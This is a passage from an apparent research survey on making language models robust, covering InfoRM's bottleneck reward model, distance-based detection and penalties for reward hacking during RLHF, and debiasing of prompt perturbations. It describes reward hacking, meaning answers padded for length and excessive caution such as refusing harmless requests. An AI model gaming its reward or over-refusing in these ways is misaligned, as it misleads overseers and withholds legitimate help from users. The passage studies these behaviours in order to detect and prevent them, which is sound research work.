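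They accept that a large language model should in theory have enough capacity, but argue that ordinary fine-tuning uses it badly. Attention gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights. Fine-tuning adds an update to each score. To suppress noise, the updates for irrelevant tokens must be strongly negative, while those for relevant tokens should be almost equal, because any difference changes how the model weighs them against each other. If the updates for two relevant tokens differ by 0.5, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 1.65.

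Their remedy passes each update u through a function that separates positive from negative values. For positive u it is:

new update = the larger of c × tanh(u) and u

For negative u, the function takes the smaller of the two. With c = 5, updates of −1 and 1 become about −3.8 and 3.8, so the gap between an irrelevant and a relevant token widens from 2 to 7.6. Updates of 2 and 3 become 4.82 and 4.98, so two relevant tokens get nearly equal weight. The method has no information penalty, and Liu and colleagues report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

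They discuss the objection that a model has many attention heads, so one could filter while another reasons. They reply that fine-tuning usually changes an existing model too little to create this division of labour. They also cite an earlier finding that specially designed fine-tuning helps less with modern models, which is a reason to be cautious about their own method.

The order of the prompt can also cause difficulty. A language model processes text from left to right, so if the passages come before the question, it computes their features without access to the question. A bottleneck would share this difficulty, because a penalty on those features could remove the one detail needed to answer. The CoRP paper attributes its robot policy's failures to a similar problem, because its penalty did not depend on the instruction. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their filter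 the question along with the passages.

### A bottleneck in the scorer

Many language models go through a training stage in which a second model, the reward model, scores their answers. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, using this formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

p(A preferred) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

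The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned that people often prefer longer answers, the language model can raise its score by adding words without improving the content. This is called reward hacking. Another common form is excessive caution, such as refusing harmless requests.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent reward hacking by putting a variational bottleneck in the reward model. X is a prompt with its answers, Z is the code that the scorer computes for each answer, and Y records which answer people preferred. The loss is the usual preference loss plus the Gaussian penalty for both answers:

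loss = −ln sigmoid(score of preferred − score of rejected) + beta × (KL for preferred + KL for rejected)

A preference between two answers carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, so almost everything else in the text is redundant for the scorer. In this respect, a reward model is much closer to an image classifier than to a generator, which must preserve enough detail to write a whole answer. But the objective does not automatically remove information about length, because keeping it still reduces the prediction loss if length predicts the preference and the code has no better feature to explain that preference.

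Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation with a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the true quality of the answers. They reversed 25% of the preference labels. With an ordinary reward model, the answers' scores kept rising late in training while their true quality fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising. InfoRM was also more robust when the training prompts came from a different dataset.

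They then trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama 2, with real human preferences. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of models trained using other scorers. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons the InfoRM-trained model won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent's scorer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (unfamiliar prompts) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
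| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty on the language model | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of scorers | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| One scorer with averaged weights | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The KL penalty in the second row keeps the language model's word choices close to those it made before this training stage, whereas the bottleneck penalty acts on the scorer's code.

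Models trained with InfoRM won more often than they lost in every comparison, but on unfamiliar prompts their lead over models trained with the averaged scorer was only about one point. They also wrote shorter answers than models trained with an ordinary scorer, as expected if the bottleneck reduced the reward for length, but this alone does not prove that the code no longer records length. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and Miao and colleagues found that the win rates changed with the wording of its instructions.

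### Distance as a warning and a penalty

The compressed codes can also help detect reward hacking. When Miao and colleagues plotted them, answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking usually lay far from the answers the language model gave before training with rewards. Unusual positions were a less reliable sign of hacking in an ordinary scorer's features. The 2024 method groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original answer, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary scorer, this total rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700. Developers could stop training when they see such a jump.

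Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the original answers vary in each direction:

distance = √[(z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)]

Here m is the mean of the original answers' codes and S is their covariance matrix. Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between the two. A shift of 1 then counts as a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

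If the original codes follow a Gaussian distribution, a standard statistical test shows how unusual a given distance is. For a code with 128 dimensions, a typical distance is about 11.3, and only 1% of ordinary answers would exceed 13.0. The detector reports the share of new answers beyond that threshold. This share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as hacking began.

The 2025 version also uses the distance during training. The language model now learns to maximise:

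score − gamma × distance

Gamma sets the strength of this penalty. An answer that gets a high score by moving into an unusual region of the code space loses some of its reward. But distance measures how unusual an answer is rather than how bad it is, so the penalty could also discourage a new kind of answer that people would prefer.

The extended experiments covered four language models and revealed a weakness in using the bottleneck alone. The table compares both versions with an ordinary scorer and a KL penalty on the language model, again by percentage of wins and losses.

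| Language model | Bottleneck alone, helpfulness | Bottleneck alone, harmlessness | With distance penalty, helpfulness | With distance penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

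On harmlessness, the bottleneck alone lost to the ordinary scorer with Qwen2.5 and Llama3, the two newer models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on such prompts. Adding the distance penalty turned both losses into wins, but adding the usual KL penalty instead gave much of the same improvement. The bottleneck with the distance penalty beat the bottleneck with the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points (wins minus losses) on harmlessness, compared with 34 to 46 points on helpfulness.

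Tests of the scorers themselves give more direct evidence about the bottleneck because they do not depend on a further round of training. On preference data like that used in training, scorers with and without the bottleneck were usually about equally accurate. On RewardBench, a collection of unfamiliar comparisons, the bottleneck improved accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The gain was smaller when the ordinary scorer was more accurate. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2, but only from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5. On RM-Bench, another collection, the gains were 0.4 to 1.2 points.

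The bottleneck is in the reward model, so it can benefit the language model only through the scores used during training. The language model's own features remain uncompressed. A better reward model may help train the language model not to pad its answers, but this does not ensure that a clean prompt and a mistyped one produce similar features or answers.

### Correcting the average shift instead

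The best-tested rival method for handling altered prompts does not use a bottleneck. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that random changes to a prompt do not cancel out inside a model. Suppose one part of a network squares its input. An input of 3 gives 9, but if a perturbation adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the outputs are 16 and 4, which average 10. The perturbation raises the average output by 1 even though the average input stays the same.

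Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how far a perturbation moves an output. With C as the largest average shift across m inputs, V as a limit on the variance and phi as the permitted chance of failure, the limit is:

C + √(V × m / phi)

Making the network less sensitive can reduce V, but the limit stays large if C does. Their debiasing method reduces C directly by subtracting an estimate of the shift. In the more flexible form, the developer estimates the shift as a linear function of the features, fitted to clean prompts and their perturbed copies. This doesn't require correct answers or retraining the whole model, but it does require access to the model's weights.

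They tested three open models on classification tasks, choosing ones where the models did well on clean prompts and worse on perturbed ones. Format changes altered the layout of the prompt. Text changes included typing errors, added markup and lookalike characters. Neither set included true paraphrases, which express the same request in different words. All figures in the table are averages across tasks. The lost accuracy and the change on clean prompts are relative to accuracy on clean prompts before debiasing.

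| Change to the prompt | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

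Debiasing recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in five of the six settings. But for text changes on Llama and Olmo, it lowered accuracy on clean prompts enough that it makes sense only if damaged prompts are common. Recovery also varied greatly between tasks, most of all for Llama with format changes, where the standard deviation was 96.6 points.

The corrections made some answers provably stable. For Qwen with format changes, the share of clean prompts guaranteed to get the right answer on at least 90% of their perturbed versions rose from 9.4% to 55.7%. For Llama it rose only from 7.9% to 17.4%.

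Classification needs only the first token of the answer, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a few short generation tasks with Qwen. They corrected the network's features along the directions in which perturbations moved them most consistently. Text changes had lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 34.3 points and on TriviaQA by 35.9. Correcting the features at layer 8 recovered 68.8% and 83.4% of these losses, respectively, but the same correction at layer 32 made both scores worse. This evidence is preliminary and comes from one model, but none of the bottleneck studies of text tested a generator on clean and perturbed versions of its prompts.

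Debiasing resembles explicit alignment more than compression, because it learns from pairs. Subtracting a constant from a feature does not change its mutual information with the input. Debiasing can therefore bring the average perturbed feature closer to the clean one without discarding information, but it does not remove the variation around that average.

### The missing experiment

Neither Zhu's filter nor InfoRM places a bottleneck inside the text generator. Vittle places one inside a language model and was tested with altered questions, but every question came with an image. To find out whether compression makes a text-only model's answers more consistent, researchers would need to train the model with a bottleneck inside it and compare its answers on clean and perturbed versions of the same prompts.

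The comparison should include the same model with the noisy layer but beta = 0, a model trained on pairs without a compression term, and a debiasing method. The perturbations should include paraphrases and irrelevant passages as well as typing errors. Designing the network may be the hardest part. Vittle needed a path around the bottleneck for its training to converge. A text generator may need one too, and it would have to be narrow enough for the penalty to have an effect.
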